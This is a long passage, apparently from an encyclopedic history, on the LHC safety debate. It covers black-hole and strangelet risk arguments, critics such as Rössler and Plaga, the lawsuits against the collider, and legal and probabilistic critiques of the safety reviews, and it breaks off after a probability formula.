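How fast a black hole would grow depends on the distance over which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. Within that distance, called the crossover radius, gravity strengthens very steeply as two objects approach each other. Beyond it, gravity has only its ordinary Newtonian strength. If the crossover radius is smaller than an atom, the black hole would grow mostly through ordinary gravity, and because such a light object hardly attracts anything, this would take something like 100 billion years. A larger crossover radius shortens this time in proportion. At 200 angstroms, each of the two slowest stages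 would still take more than three billion years, and together they would outlast the Sun.

Giddings and Mangano calculated the fastest growth they could justify for a black hole inside the Earth. They assumed that it absorbed every nucleus it captured and that the Earth's interior resisted no more than a freely flowing fluid would. Even so, the growth took tens of thousands of years in the worst cases, compared with minutes in Wagner's letter. Giddings and Mangano wrote that such times were still "too short to provide comfortable constraints", so they needed other evidence for crossover radii above 200 angstroms.

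### White dwarfs and neutron stars

The reviewers found evidence against dangerous black holes in the survival of dense stars such as white dwarfs. A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. A neutral black hole that would pass straight through the Earth would be slowed and trapped by the denser matter in a white dwarf. It would then grow about 19,000 times as fast as it would in the Earth. If black holes of this kind existed, cosmic rays would already have produced them in white dwarfs, and they would have destroyed the stars.

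For the stars, Giddings and Mangano reversed their assumptions and made growth as slow as they could justify. Even then, a black hole with a crossover radius of 15 angstroms or more would consume a white dwarf within about five million years, and astronomers know of white dwarfs far older than that. So if the crossover radius is below 200 angstroms, the Earth is safe because growth is too slow, and if it is above 15 angstroms, the old white dwarfs show that these black holes do not exist. The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies at every possible value.

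The table gives the results for different numbers of extra dimensions. The result for a single extra dimension is based on the largest crossover radius that experiments allowed, about a fifth of a millimetre.

| Extra dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hundreds of thousands of years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 2 | Tens of thousands of years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
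| 3 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 4 to 7 | About 100 billion years | 10 million years (neutron star) |

A suitable white dwarf must be old, have a fairly weak magnetic field, and be heavy enough to stop the black hole. With two extra dimensions, stopping the heaviest black hole the LHC could make would take about half the matter that lies along the diameter of a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun. With three, it would take a star at least 1.1 times as heavy as the Sun. The magnetic field must be below a few hundred thousand gauss, because in a stronger one the cosmic rays would lose too much energy before they reached the surface.

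Giddings and Mangano listed eight stars that qualified, with masses from 0.97 to 1.25 times the Sun's and ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. Four were at least about a billion years old. The mass of the oldest was somewhat uncertain, but the argument does not depend on any single star. Even if all the cosmic rays were iron nuclei, and under the least favourable assumptions about how efficiently collisions make black holes, each star would have trapped more than a hundred black holes in 50 million years. When the expected number is that high, the chance that a star trapped none is negligible, which avoids the problem Kent had found in the Moon argument.

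Neutron stars are denser still and would stop any black hole at once, but the argument based on them is weaker. Their magnetic fields are at least a few hundred times stronger than a suitable white dwarf's, and most cosmic rays would lose too much energy in them to make a black hole. Giddings and Mangano described two ways a black hole could still end up in a neutron star. Many neutron stars orbit an ordinary star, and a cosmic ray hitting that star could make a neutral black hole, which could then fly into the neutron star unaffected by the field. Neutrinos from space could also make a black hole, since magnetic fields do not affect them. The first way requires enough of the cosmic rays to be light particles such as protons, and the second requires a supply of very energetic neutrinos that theorists expected but nobody had yet measured.

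The LSAG's shorter report left out these reservations and presented white dwarfs and neutron stars as equally good evidence. This overstated the evidence from neutron stars but did not affect the conclusion about the Earth, because that evidence is essential only if there are four or more extra dimensions, in which case the Earth would survive for about 100 billion years anyway.

The paper concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but it did not put a probability on disaster. *Probing the Improbable* nevertheless praises its structure, in which each argument applies if the one before it fails. Critics had no risk bound to multiply by the world's population, as Kent had done in 2003, so they turned to the chance that the argument itself contained a mistake. That dispute continued long after the collider had started.

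### An ice cube in a furnace

The reviewers had less astronomical evidence to rely on for strangelets. The supernova bound was far weaker for the LHC than for RHIC, and Ellis and colleagues cited the argument without recalculating it. They argued instead, using RHIC's data, that the LHC was less likely to make a strangelet than RHIC had been.

The reviewers' main argument was that the collisions would be too hot for strangelets to survive. If strangelets exist, forces about as strong as those in an ordinary nucleus hold them together, so a temperature of tens of billions of degrees would break them up. Collisions between heavy nuclei produce temperatures above a trillion degrees. The Brookhaven panel had compared making a strangelet in such a collision to making an ice cube in a furnace, and the LSAG repeated the comparison.

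Physicists had since tested at RHIC whether a collision behaves like a furnace. If it does, its temperature should determine how many particles of each kind come out. They counted the particles and found that a single temperature, about 1.6 trillion degrees, accounted for the proportions of every kind, even the rare Omega particle, which contains three strange quarks.

In the same model, each extra proton or neutron makes a clump about 300 times rarer at this temperature. A nucleus of ten is about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ times as common as a single proton or neutron, and a nucleus of twenty about 10⁻⁴⁹ times. The LSAG expected the LHC to produce at most about 10¹⁰ sufficiently direct collisions between lead nuclei in ten years, each yielding hundreds of protons and neutrons. That gives a chance of about 10⁻¹³, or one in ten trillion, that the whole programme would make even one ordinary nucleus of ten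 in this way. A strangelet of the same size should be rarer still, and theorists thought smaller strangelets were very unlikely to be stable.

Higher energy also makes strangelets less likely to form, because they need protons and neutrons as raw material. In a more violent collision, the original protons and neutrons spread over a larger volume. Physicists had already seen this happen as they moved from older machines to RHIC, and they expected it to continue at the LHC.

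The 2003 group had considered two other ways to make a strangelet. In coalescence, particles that are close together stick to one another as the debris cools. RHIC made light nuclei at the rate the 2003 group had assumed, and at that rate a clump of twenty particles is about as unlikely to form by coalescence as by thermal production. In distillation, the hot matter gives off strange antiquarks as it cools, leaving a lump rich in strange quarks. This requires hot matter that contains many protons and neutrons and lasts long enough to cool gradually. The hot matter at RHIC contained few protons and neutrons and flew apart within about 10⁻²³ seconds.

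RHIC also helped with a weakness in the Brookhaven panel's argument from the Moon, which depended on whether collisions between iron nuclei could stand in for those between gold nuclei. RHIC had collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same furnace model described the results. A direct search at RHIC found no strangelets. It limited those heavy and long-lived enough for the detector to register to fewer than one per million head-on gold collisions.

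The figure of 10⁻¹³ is reliable only if strangelets form the same way as ordinary particles and nuclei. RHIC's measurements support that assumption for particles with up to three strange quarks, but a dangerous strangelet would need more. Still, the point about heat holds for any loosely bound object, whatever it is made of. The LSAG also noted that the LHC's first thousand heavy-nucleus collisions would be enough for a first test of the furnace model.

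### Who checked the review

The president of the CERN Council, which governs the laboratory, asked the Council's Scientific Policy Committee for a second opinion on the LSAG's report and the Giddings and Mangano paper. The committee advises the Council on the scientific merit of CERN's plans, as Johnson (2009) explains in *The Black Hole Case*, an article on the legal questions. Five physicists examined the two documents: Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft (who had won the Nobel Prize in 1999), Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner.

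The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* endorsed the LSAG's conclusions in full. It described the move from theory to astronomical observation as the main advance on the earlier reviews. It was more cautious than the LSAG about the arguments from white dwarfs and neutron stars. It called the white dwarf argument entirely valid for the LHC but said it would need more work before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders. It said the neutron star argument would extend to higher energies but relied on properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos that still needed confirmation.

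Two of the five had written work that the LSAG relied on. Braun-Munzinger had helped develop the furnace model, and the LSAG cited a paper by 't Hooft for the argument that a black hole can decay back into the particles that made it. This work made them well qualified to judge the review, but it also meant that they were not complete outsiders to it.

The executive committee of the American Physical Society's Division of Particles and Fields, which represents particle physicists in the United States, also endorsed the LSAG's report, and the *Journal of Physics G* published it. CERN now had approval from outside its own staff, but almost all of it came from within particle physics.

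### Rössler's objection

Otto Rössler, a chemist at the University of Tübingen known for his work on chaos theory, thought the reviewers were wrong about the basic properties of black holes. He reinterpreted the equations that describe the simplest kind of black hole and concluded that black holes can neither evaporate nor carry electric charge. He also argued that a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow at an accelerating rate and could consume the planet within months or years.

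Rössler took his concerns to CERN in July 2008. Hermann Nicolai, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics in Potsdam, examined his argument and rejected it, finding that Rössler had misunderstood general relativity and that his reasoning was inconsistent. The safety case did not depend on Nicolai being right, because Giddings and Mangano had already assumed that black holes were stable and neutral, and any that grew faster than expected should also have destroyed the white dwarfs faster.

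### Plaga's black hole that stops growing

Rainer Plaga, a German astrophysicist, raised a more serious challenge in August 2008. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga 2008), he accepted Giddings and Mangano's calculations and called their paper excellent, but objected that they had considered only two possibilities: a black hole that evaporates at once and one that does not radiate. He proposed a third, based on a published model by the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which a small black hole radiates very weakly at first and more strongly as it gains mass.

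In Plaga's example, a black hole trapped in the Earth grows to about a kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. By then it radiates so strongly that the radiation's pressure holds back the surrounding matter, and it can take in only as much as it gives off. It stops growing but still converts about 17,000 tonnes of the Earth into radiation every year. Its power is about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, a third of what the Earth receives from the Sun and equal to a 12-megaton bomb every second. Near the surface, it would first destroy CERN and its surroundings. Deeper down, it would eventually overheat the planet.

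The same black hole would barely affect a white dwarf. It would give off less than a millionth of the Sun's light, about 10,000 times less than the star already loses as it cools, and would take far longer than the age of the universe to consume the star, so old white dwarfs would not be evidence against it. Plaga had described a disaster that would ruin the Earth but leave the stars looking normal, which was what Giddings and Mangano had tried to rule out.

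Giddings and Mangano replied within weeks in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). In standard theory, smaller black holes radiate more power. They put the size of Plaga's black hole, a ten-millionth of a metre, into the standard formula and got a ten-millionth of a watt, which made Plaga's figure about 10²³ times too high. They traced the error to a formula that assumes the ordinary relation between a black hole's mass and its size. With ordinary gravity, a one-kilogram black hole would be vastly smaller than Plaga's and would therefore radiate vastly more power. They added that his result contradicted his own premise that Hawking radiation was weaker than usual.

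In a revised version of his paper, Plaga replied that his critics had objected to something he had not done. He said he had used the formula from Casadio and Harms's model, not the standard one, and had used the ordinary relation only to fix its scale. This is a fair account of his method, but it does not explain why a black hole of that size should be so much brighter in a model meant to weaken the radiation than in standard theory.

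Another paper, which had appeared shortly before Plaga's, also claimed to cover every case. Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker (2008), in *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC*, sorted black holes by how strongly they radiate:

- A black hole that radiates strongly loses mass at least 10³⁰ times as fast as it could gain it, so it vanishes.
- One that hardly radiates either keeps some charge, in which case the Earth or the Sun would have stopped those made by cosmic rays, or loses its charge, in which case white dwarfs would have.
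- One that radiates weakly cannot shed its charge quickly enough to avoid being stopped in the same way.

The paper presented this as an independent argument, though it thanked Mangano for his comments and acknowledged a discussion with Plaga. Its scheme does not quite cover Plaga's case. It allows for rapid loss of charge only when a black hole hardly radiates, while Plaga combined rapid loss of charge with weak radiation. He complained that the paper had put his proposal in the wrong category.

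### The model's own authors

In January 2009, Casadio and Harms joined the argument over the model that Plaga had borrowed from them. In *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*, Casadio, Fabi and Harms (2009) used it to calculate how a black hole's mass and speed would change over time. They agreed that a black hole might live long enough to leave the LHC and enter the Earth, but found that it would either shrink from the start or grow a little and then evaporate. It would never become large enough to draw in whole atoms, which is when growth becomes dangerous.

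This was useful support for CERN from the people who knew the model best, but it also helped Plaga on one point. They took seriously the possibility that black holes could radiate far more weakly than standard theory predicts, which Giddings and Mangano had called implausible.

The disagreement was over the critical mass, the mass at which a growing black hole starts to behave as it would under ordinary gravity. The larger this mass is, the more weakly a small black hole radiates and the longer it survives. Casadio and colleagues put the critical mass at no more than about 100 kilograms. Plaga agreed that a critical mass below about 10,000 kilograms was harmless, but he had assumed 190,000 kilograms in his example.

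Casadio and colleagues got their figure by assuming that the extra dimension affects gravity at distances up to about one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). Experiments at the time allowed anything up to 44 micrometres. The critical mass rises with the square of this distance, so increasing the distance from 1 to 44 micrometres multiplies the mass by almost 2,000, to more than 100,000 kilograms. Plaga calculated that growth could become catastrophic if the true distance was more than about 15 micrometres. His arithmetic is correct, and Casadio and colleagues gave no good reason to exclude distances between 15 and 44 micrometres.

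That left a gap in one model, which was far from evidence of danger. The gap would matter only if space had an extra dimension of this particular kind, close to the largest size that experiments still allowed. Gravity would also have to become strong at energies the LHC could reach, and the alternative formula for the radiation would have to be right. The black hole would then have to lose its charge quickly and be moving slowly enough when it formed to stay in the Earth.

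Plaga had raised a second objection, which Giddings and Mangano did not address in their reply. They had assumed that any black hole would have at least three times the mass at which gravity becomes strong, because existing theory is reliable only above that point. Plaga pointed out that lighter black holes might form too, and that nobody could say how they would behave. If they interacted with matter more weakly than expected, they might pass through white dwarfs as easily as through ordinary stars, and the survival of old white dwarfs would no longer be evidence that such black holes were harmless.

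He suggested that CERN raise the LHC's energy in small steps, perhaps doubling it each time, and check for signs of danger before going further. He wanted physicists to analyse more than the one collision in ten million that they planned to record, and he wanted the detectors to recognise a long-lived black hole so that operators could stop the machine immediately. He did not ask CERN to abandon the collider. CERN had intended to begin at more than five times the energy of any earlier collider. Technical problems later led it to cut that to three and a half times.

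## Public alarm, the decision to start, and the lawsuits, 2008 to 2012

By August 2008, when Plaga posted his paper, the argument had spread well beyond physicists, and *The Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Sydney Morning Herald* and many other papers were reporting fears that the LHC would end the world. Members of the LHC team received death threats, along with emails and phone calls demanding that they stop. Rössler was due to meet the Swiss president, Pascal Couchepin, but the meeting did not take place, reportedly because Rössler and his allies would have used it for publicity. On 9 September, the day before the machine started, Romania's Conservative Party protested outside the European Commission's office in Bucharest. The next day in India, a 16-year-old girl distressed by television predictions of doomsday took her own life.

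Wagner later said on *The Daily Show*, an American comedy programme, that the LHC had a 50% chance of destroying the Earth, because it would either happen or not. This does not follow, since two possible outcomes need not be equally likely, as with winning or losing a lottery.

It is unclear how many people shared the fear. In a talk at CERN on 14 August 2008, John Ellis of the LSAG mentioned a poll in which most respondents thought the LHC was not worth the risk. Johnson, who describes the talk in his article on the legal questions, does not say who ran the poll or how they chose respondents. The American news site MSNBC also surveyed its readers, but only those who chose to answer took part, so the result is weak evidence of what the public thought.

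Ellis wanted his talk to give CERN's staff arguments they could use with outsiders. He told them he worried less about the LHC harming humanity than about humanity harming the LHC. He said the best answer to the critics was to get the machine working, and that within a few weeks everyone would know the LSAG was right. Johnson objected that a few weeks of running couldn't show this, because a black hole might grow unnoticed inside the Earth for far longer.

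### Who approved the collider

The decision to build the LHC was more than ten years old by then. CERN belongs to its member states, which in 2008 were twenty European countries. Each has one vote on the CERN Council, and most decisions need only a simple majority. According to *CERN*, an introduction to the laboratory (Schmeling, 2007), the Council approved the LHC in 1994 and made the final decision to build it in 1996. (Johnson gives an earlier date, 1991.) The member states had therefore committed themselves before the RHIC scare, and several years before theorists showed that the LHC might make black holes.

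The Council received the LSAG's review in June 2008, less than three months before the collider started. CERN had nearly finished building the collider by then, and Johnson puts the cost of the hardware at $10 billion or more. If the reviewers had found a danger, the Council would have had to shelve a project that had occupied almost the whole laboratory.

At least one member state, Germany, examined the fears itself. The research service of its parliament, the Bundestag, produced a report on all four in June 2008 and revised it in September. No country held a referendum on the matter.

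On 10 September 2008 CERN sent the first beams around the ring. Nothing collided that day, so none of the feared objects could have formed. Nine days later a faulty electrical connection caused an arc that punctured the vessel holding the liquid helium that cools the magnets. So much helium escaped so forcefully that it tore part of the machine from its anchors in the concrete floor. The Local reported that the repairs took 14 months.

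A fifth and more obscure fear concerned the helium involved in the accident. Alan Gillis, a science blogger, had suggested that it might explode like a miniature supernova and destroy part of Switzerland and France. Physicists had seen a tiny explosion of this kind, called a bosenova, in ultra-cold rubidium. Two theorists at CERN replied that month that helium was too different from rubidium for this to happen.

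The first collisions came in November 2009, and by the end of the year collision energies had reached about 2.4 TeV, slightly above the previous record. Collisions at 7 TeV began on 30 March 2010.

### The American lawsuits

Opponents of the LHC brought cases in the United States, Switzerland and Germany and at the European Court of Human Rights. The courts rejected all of them, but for very different reasons, and most never considered whether the collider was dangerous.

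| Court | Why the challenge failed | Did the judges consider the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich district court, case filed June 2008 | CERN has immunity in Switzerland | No |
| European Court of Human Rights, August 2008 | The court gave no reasons for refusing an emergency order | Unknown |
| Cologne and Münster administrative courts, September to December 2008 | Harm was not likely enough, and the German government had assessed the risk properly | Only by checking the government's assessment |
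| US District Court, Hawaii, September 2008 | The US part in the project was too small | No |
| German Federal Constitutional Court, February 2010 | The complaint did not show how the danger would arise | They considered the state of scientific opinion |
| US Court of Appeals, August 2010 | The plaintiff had no standing to sue | They found no credible threat, without discussing the physics |
| Cologne and Münster administrative courts, 2011 and 2012 | The judges in Münster saw no evidence against CERN's safety reports | Yes, by relying on the reports |

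Wagner had already sued the US Department of Energy in San Francisco in 1999 to stop RHIC. The next year, he sued the company that ran Brookhaven, this time in New York. The New York court dismissed that case because it belonged in San Francisco. The San Francisco court dismissed the 1999 case but left him free to come back with new information.

In March 2008 Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, sued again, in Hawaii, where he lived. The Spanish science writer Luis Sancho joined him. They sued two federal agencies that had paid for part of the LHC, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, as well as CERN and the American laboratory Fermilab. They asked the court to keep the machine off for four months after CERN published its new safety review, and then until someone had shown that it was reasonably safe.

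The plaintiffs had to find an American law that applied to a machine on the Swiss border. They chose the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions" before taking them. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii therefore had to decide whether the American contribution to the LHC was such an action. It considered how much of the money was American and how much control that money gave the United States.

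The United States had given $531 million, about 9% of a construction cost that the government put at $5.84 billion. In earlier cases, judges had found that 10% was too little. Money the agencies planned to spend on running the experiments did not count, because they had not yet irreversibly committed it. As for control, the Americans had agreed to help build 38 of about 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of the four detectors. They could attend the CERN Council's meetings but not vote.

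Judge Helen Gillmor concluded that this was not a major federal action. That law was the only basis for bringing the case to her court, so she had no jurisdiction and dismissed it on 26 September. She had already rejected the plaintiffs' arguments based on two European policy documents, including one on the precautionary principle (the idea that people should guard against a plausible danger before it is fully proven), because neither was part of American law. Before ruling, she read a brief from three physicists, including Frank Wilczek, who had answered Wagner's letter in 1999.

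Gillmor did not decide whether the LHC was safe. She wrote that the case reflected a disagreement among scientists and that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that people should take such disagreements to the political process. That process could do little for Americans who were worried about the LHC, because their government had no vote at CERN and had already delivered its share of the machine.

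A different lawsuit might have got further, but nobody appears to have tried. Cuniberti (2008) pointed out in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* that Gillmor had ruled only on the powers of federal courts, so a state court might still have been able to hear the case. Johnson thought the best place to sue CERN itself was Illinois, because Fermilab was due to process about an eighth of the LHC's data there and CERN has no immunity in the United States.

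Sancho still called the suit "an unbelievable success" because he believed it had forced CERN to carry out a safety study. CERN's spokesman, James Gillies, called this "absolute nonsense" in Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*. Gillies was right about the timing, since CERN had published its first review in 2003 and set up the LSAG in 2007, before the plaintiffs sued.

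Wagner appealed, and in *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against him on a different ground, that he had no standing to sue. A plaintiff in a federal court has to show a real or credibly threatened injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling would help. The judges found that Wagner had shown none of these. He had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", which they considered too speculative. The US government did not control the LHC, so its failure to write an environmental study would not be the cause of the Earth's destruction. And since Wagner had never properly served CERN, which ran the LHC, with the lawsuit, a ruling in his favour would not have bound it.

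The judges found no "credible threat" without discussing any evidence about black holes or strangelets, so their finding was not a verdict on the physics. They also gave two other reasons for ruling against Wagner that would have applied however dangerous the LHC was. They did not ask whether a threat to everyone on Earth should count at a lower probability than a threat to one person, although German judges had already asked this.

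### The European lawsuits

A suit filed in Zurich in June 2008 failed without a hearing on the danger, because CERN's treaty with Switzerland protects it from Swiss courts. CERN has a similar treaty with France. In return for this immunity, CERN has to offer another way to settle private legal disputes, such as arbitration. Johnson found no sign that any opponent had asked for arbitration, and he doubted it would have helped, since CERN would have set the rules.

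On 26 August a group led by Rössler filed a case at the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the LHC put the lives of Europeans at risk. They also asked for an emergency order to stop the start-up. Three days later the court refused the order in a short email that gave no reasons. The blog Science 2.0 reported that the main case would continue, but without the order CERN could start the machine.

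German courts gave the opponents a fuller answer. A German citizen living in Zurich feared that the LHC might destroy the Earth in less than five years. She could not sue CERN in Germany either, so she sued the German government to make it use its membership of CERN to limit the LHC to energies that older accelerators had already reached. The administrative court in Cologne ruled against her on 8 September 2008, two days before the first beam, and the higher court in Münster rejected her appeals later that year.

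She then complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the government had failed to protect her right to life. The court refused to take up the complaint, but it set out when a state must act on a warning of catastrophe (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010).

Under its strict standard, the greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must step in. An "apocalyptic" disaster must be ruled out for all practical purposes on the basis of current scientific knowledge. If scientists are seriously discussing an intelligible way for it to happen, or cannot completely exclude one, the state must take precautions and may not take part in the activity itself.

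The woman still lost, because the judges held that the right to life does not oblige the state to disprove every warning by experiment. They reasoned that some uncertainty always remains at the limits of knowledge and that everyone has to live with it, because otherwise large experiments in basic science would hardly be possible. According to the judges, even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain assumptions. Most scientists who had studied the question thought those assumptions could not hold. In the English version given by *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about."

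The judges also held that weighing rival scientific opinions was the government's job. A court could check whether the government had done this responsibly, but could not settle a scientific dispute itself. The German government had concluded that the LHC was safe, and the lower courts had been entitled to accept that conclusion.

This makes the standard less strict than it looks. Scientists must be able to rule out an apocalyptic disaster, but the government decides whether they have done so, and it has to ask scientists. For example, most of the physicists who replied to Plaga thought they had ruled out the black hole he described. A judge who cannot follow the calculations has little choice but to go with the majority, even though the discussion of the black hole in several physics papers might seem enough to call for precautions.

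The woman sued again to stop the collider. The Cologne court rejected the case in January 2011, and the Münster court rejected her appeal in October 2012. By then the LHC had been colliding protons for almost three years, and CERN had announced that July that it had found what might be the Higgs boson, the particle that many physicists had most hoped to find with the collider.

The 2012 ruling came closest to a judgment on the physics. The judges relied on CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reviews and found "no evidence to doubt the correctness of these safety reports", as quoted in Vice's *CERN Is Not Creating World-Destroying Black Holes, Court Rules*. They did not check the reviewers' arguments themselves, and the reviews came from the organisation the plaintiff wanted to stop.

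### When every expert has a stake

Johnson, then a law professor at the University of North Dakota, considered what a judge should do if one of these cases reached the question of whether the collider was dangerous. Under one test that American courts use, a judge can halt an activity until trial if the plaintiff raises serious questions and would suffer far more without the order than the defendant would with it. The second condition is easily met, because a halt would delay a major experiment for years and leave thousands of people without work to do, but a disaster would kill everyone. So the outcome depends on whether the questions are serious.

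There is some precedent for courts acting to prevent an unlikely disaster. In 1946 a federal appeals court heard a case about a coal company that was removing the rock pillars supporting its mine under a Kentucky mountainside. A railway ran below, and a landslide might have hit a passing train. The trial judge had thought this too improbable to justify an order, but the appeals court disagreed, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". If judges applied that literally in cases like the LHC's, anyone who could describe a disaster in difficult enough mathematics could stop any experiment. Johnson saw this danger, but he also thought it unacceptable for courts to refuse to hear such cases.

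A judge could not work out the answer alone. The hearing might be ten days after the plaintiffs filed their case, and Ellis thought the paper by Giddings and Mangano might be too hard even for well-educated physicists from other fields. Judges normally turn to expert witnesses for help, but Johnson argued that every expert on the LHC had a personal stake in the outcome, since supporters were afraid of losing their livelihoods and opponents thought the collider might kill them.

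American courts have rules for deciding which scientific testimony to admit, and Johnson thought they did not work in this case. A judge is supposed to ask whether anyone can test the theory, but a test that proved the critics right would destroy the Earth. The judge should also ask whether other scientists have reviewed the work, but physicists had examined the critics' papers too, if only online. Finally, the judge should ask whether most scientists in the field accept the theory. Most particle physicists accepted CERN's view, but the critics' complaint was that these physicists had misjudged the risk of their own experiment, so their agreement could not settle the dispute.

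Johnson did not think cost-benefit analysis would help either. Richard Posner, the judge who wrote about catastrophic risks, had tried it on RHIC. Over ten years, Posner put the benefits at $2.1 billion and the costs at $1.7 billion. He then assumed a 1 in 10 million chance each year of a disaster that would cost $500 trillion, which added $500 million to the costs and gave RHIC a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised the yearly benefit from $250 million to $350 million and cut the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and the result became a net gain of $1.1 billion. Posner had admitted to plucking the benefit figure "out of the air", so a judge would have no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

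Johnson's solution was for judges to stop trying to assess the physics and look at how the physicists had reached their conclusions. He proposed four things to examine:

- **The theory.** A judge should trust a theory less if it is new or if physicists are still arguing about it. Ellis himself had called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject".
- **The work.** Long chains of argument and uncertain data leave more room for error, and so does a history of mistakes. Kent had found conceptual errors in both of the reviews of RHIC.
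- **Honest self-deception.** Sensible people can talk one another out of their doubts. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that hit the wing.
- **Self-interest.** The judge should ask what the experts stood to lose. CERN had given up most of its other research for the LHC, and Mangano, who co-wrote the main paper on black holes, said in a talk in 2008 that most member governments were "desperately waiting" for a chance to close the laboratory.

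Johnson wrote that his quick attempt to apply these tests "looks unpromising for CERN". He considered a disaster unlikely but plausible enough to deserve a proper hearing, and he took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider.

The tests suit judges, who already know how to question witnesses about their motives and mistakes. But they measure how far to trust the people who say an experiment is safe, and people with a strong interest in an answer can still be right. Most large projects at the frontier of physics would do badly on the tests, because the theory is nearly always new and the scientists' careers nearly always depend on the result. A judge would still need some idea of whether the feared disaster was physically possible in order to distinguish the LHC from those other projects.

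Johnson also exaggerated when he said that every expert had a stake of this kind. Nicolai, who rejected Rössler's argument, did not depend on CERN for his job. Astronomers had measured the old white dwarfs for reasons unrelated to the LHC. Self-interest might have led CERN's physicists to persuade themselves that the machine was safe, but it gave them no reason to start one they believed was deadly, since they would have died too.

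Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, found that American law leaves federal agencies almost entirely free to decide whether their own experiments, including RHIC, are safe enough. People can sue the government for negligence, but not over decisions that the law leaves to an agency's judgement, and they can win only compensation after the harm is done. Another law lets courts review agencies' actions, but it was written in 1946 with rules and formal rulings in mind, and judges can easily avoid applying it to a laboratory experiment.

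He contrasted this with the way agencies treat private companies, where regulators often step in when a product or factory has a one in a million chance of killing a single person. Yet the Department of Energy started RHIC after one calculation had put the risk of destroying the Earth at no more than 1 in 10,000. By Johnson's arithmetic, that could mean more than 700,000 expected deaths. The comparison is a little unfair, because 1 in 10,000 was only an upper limit on the risk. But Johnson was right that nobody outside the department had the job of deciding whether the panel's case for safety was good enough.

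He wanted judges to be able to review such decisions without deferring to the agency. The German Constitutional Court had taken the opposite view, that judges have no standards for replacing the government's assessment with their own. But the German government was assessing the risk of the LHC while helping to pay for it and holding a vote in how it was run.

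## The dispute over how far the safety reviews could be trusted, 2004 to 2026

Richard Posner, the judge who had tried cost-benefit analysis on RHIC, wanted to take such decisions away from the people who ran the experiments. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, he suggested that Congress create a federal board to review research in fields such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics and forbid any project it thought put human survival at undue risk. Johnson found that twelve years later, American agencies were still judging the risks of their own experiments.

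Posner complained that the four members of Brookhaven's panel were not disinterested. According to the International Business Times, which ran a call for a new review of RHIC in 2014, he noted that they either planned to take part in the experiments or had a deep interest in them. He also cited the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero's idea of using two teams, a blue team that would try to assess the danger objectively and a red team that would make a genuine effort to prove that the experiment was dangerous.

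Kapusta defended the panel. As far as he knew, its two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration and its two theorists had never written a paper together, and he added that physicists enjoy finding flaws in one another's work. But Posner had not claimed that the panelists were too close to one another, and four people can be independent of one another and still all want the machine to run. Kapusta was more sympathetic to the idea of two teams. He pointed out that Dar and colleagues had already done a red team's job by finding a flaw in the panel's argument from the Moon.

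### The price of the Earth

Posner had calculated a net loss of $100 million for RHIC. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of Posner's book, showed how little it would take to change that answer.

By Parson's account, Posner valued the loss from the end of the world at $600 trillion. He counted six billion deaths, doubled them to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000. Johnson gives the total as $500 trillion, but either figure can add about $500 million to the costs, depending on whether one discounts future years. Economists usually value a life in a rich country at a few million dollars. Posner argued for a much lower value when the chance of death is below one in a million, but Parson found none of his reasons persuasive. A conventional value would make the loss 40 to 100 times larger and bring the cost of the risk to between $20 billion and $50 billion,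 compared with benefits of $2.1 billion.

The probability was even less reliable. Posner's 1 in 10 million a year was a number he chose between the figures from Brookhaven and from Dar and colleagues. Both figures were upper limits, so a number between them is not an estimate of the probability. Kent had warned against confusing limits with estimates. Using Dar and colleagues' limit of 1 in 500 million a year reduces the charge for risk to about $10 million. Defensible choices therefore give answers that differ by a factor of thousands.

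Parson thought the exercise was useful for making people ask what a collider is worth and who should control it. But the only obvious way to reduce this risk was to stop the research, and he doubted that anyone would decide that on the basis of a calculation. He saw the decision as a choice between restraint and the pursuit of knowledge.

A reporter for Harvard's student newspaper took Posner's figures to the university's physicists, who rejected them. Hemel's *The End of the World As We Know It?* quotes John Huth, the head of the physics department, as calling the risk "for all intents and purposes, zero". His colleague Gary Feldman thought it was so close to zero that weighing it against the benefits was not useful. Posner thought that "social control of science cannot be left to the scientists". But his board would have nothing to do if the physicists were right about the number, so it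 mattered how confident anyone could be that the risk was zero.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took up that question in *Probing the Improbable*. They pointed out that a safety review cannot give the probability of a disaster. It can only give the probability of a disaster if its own argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

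P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

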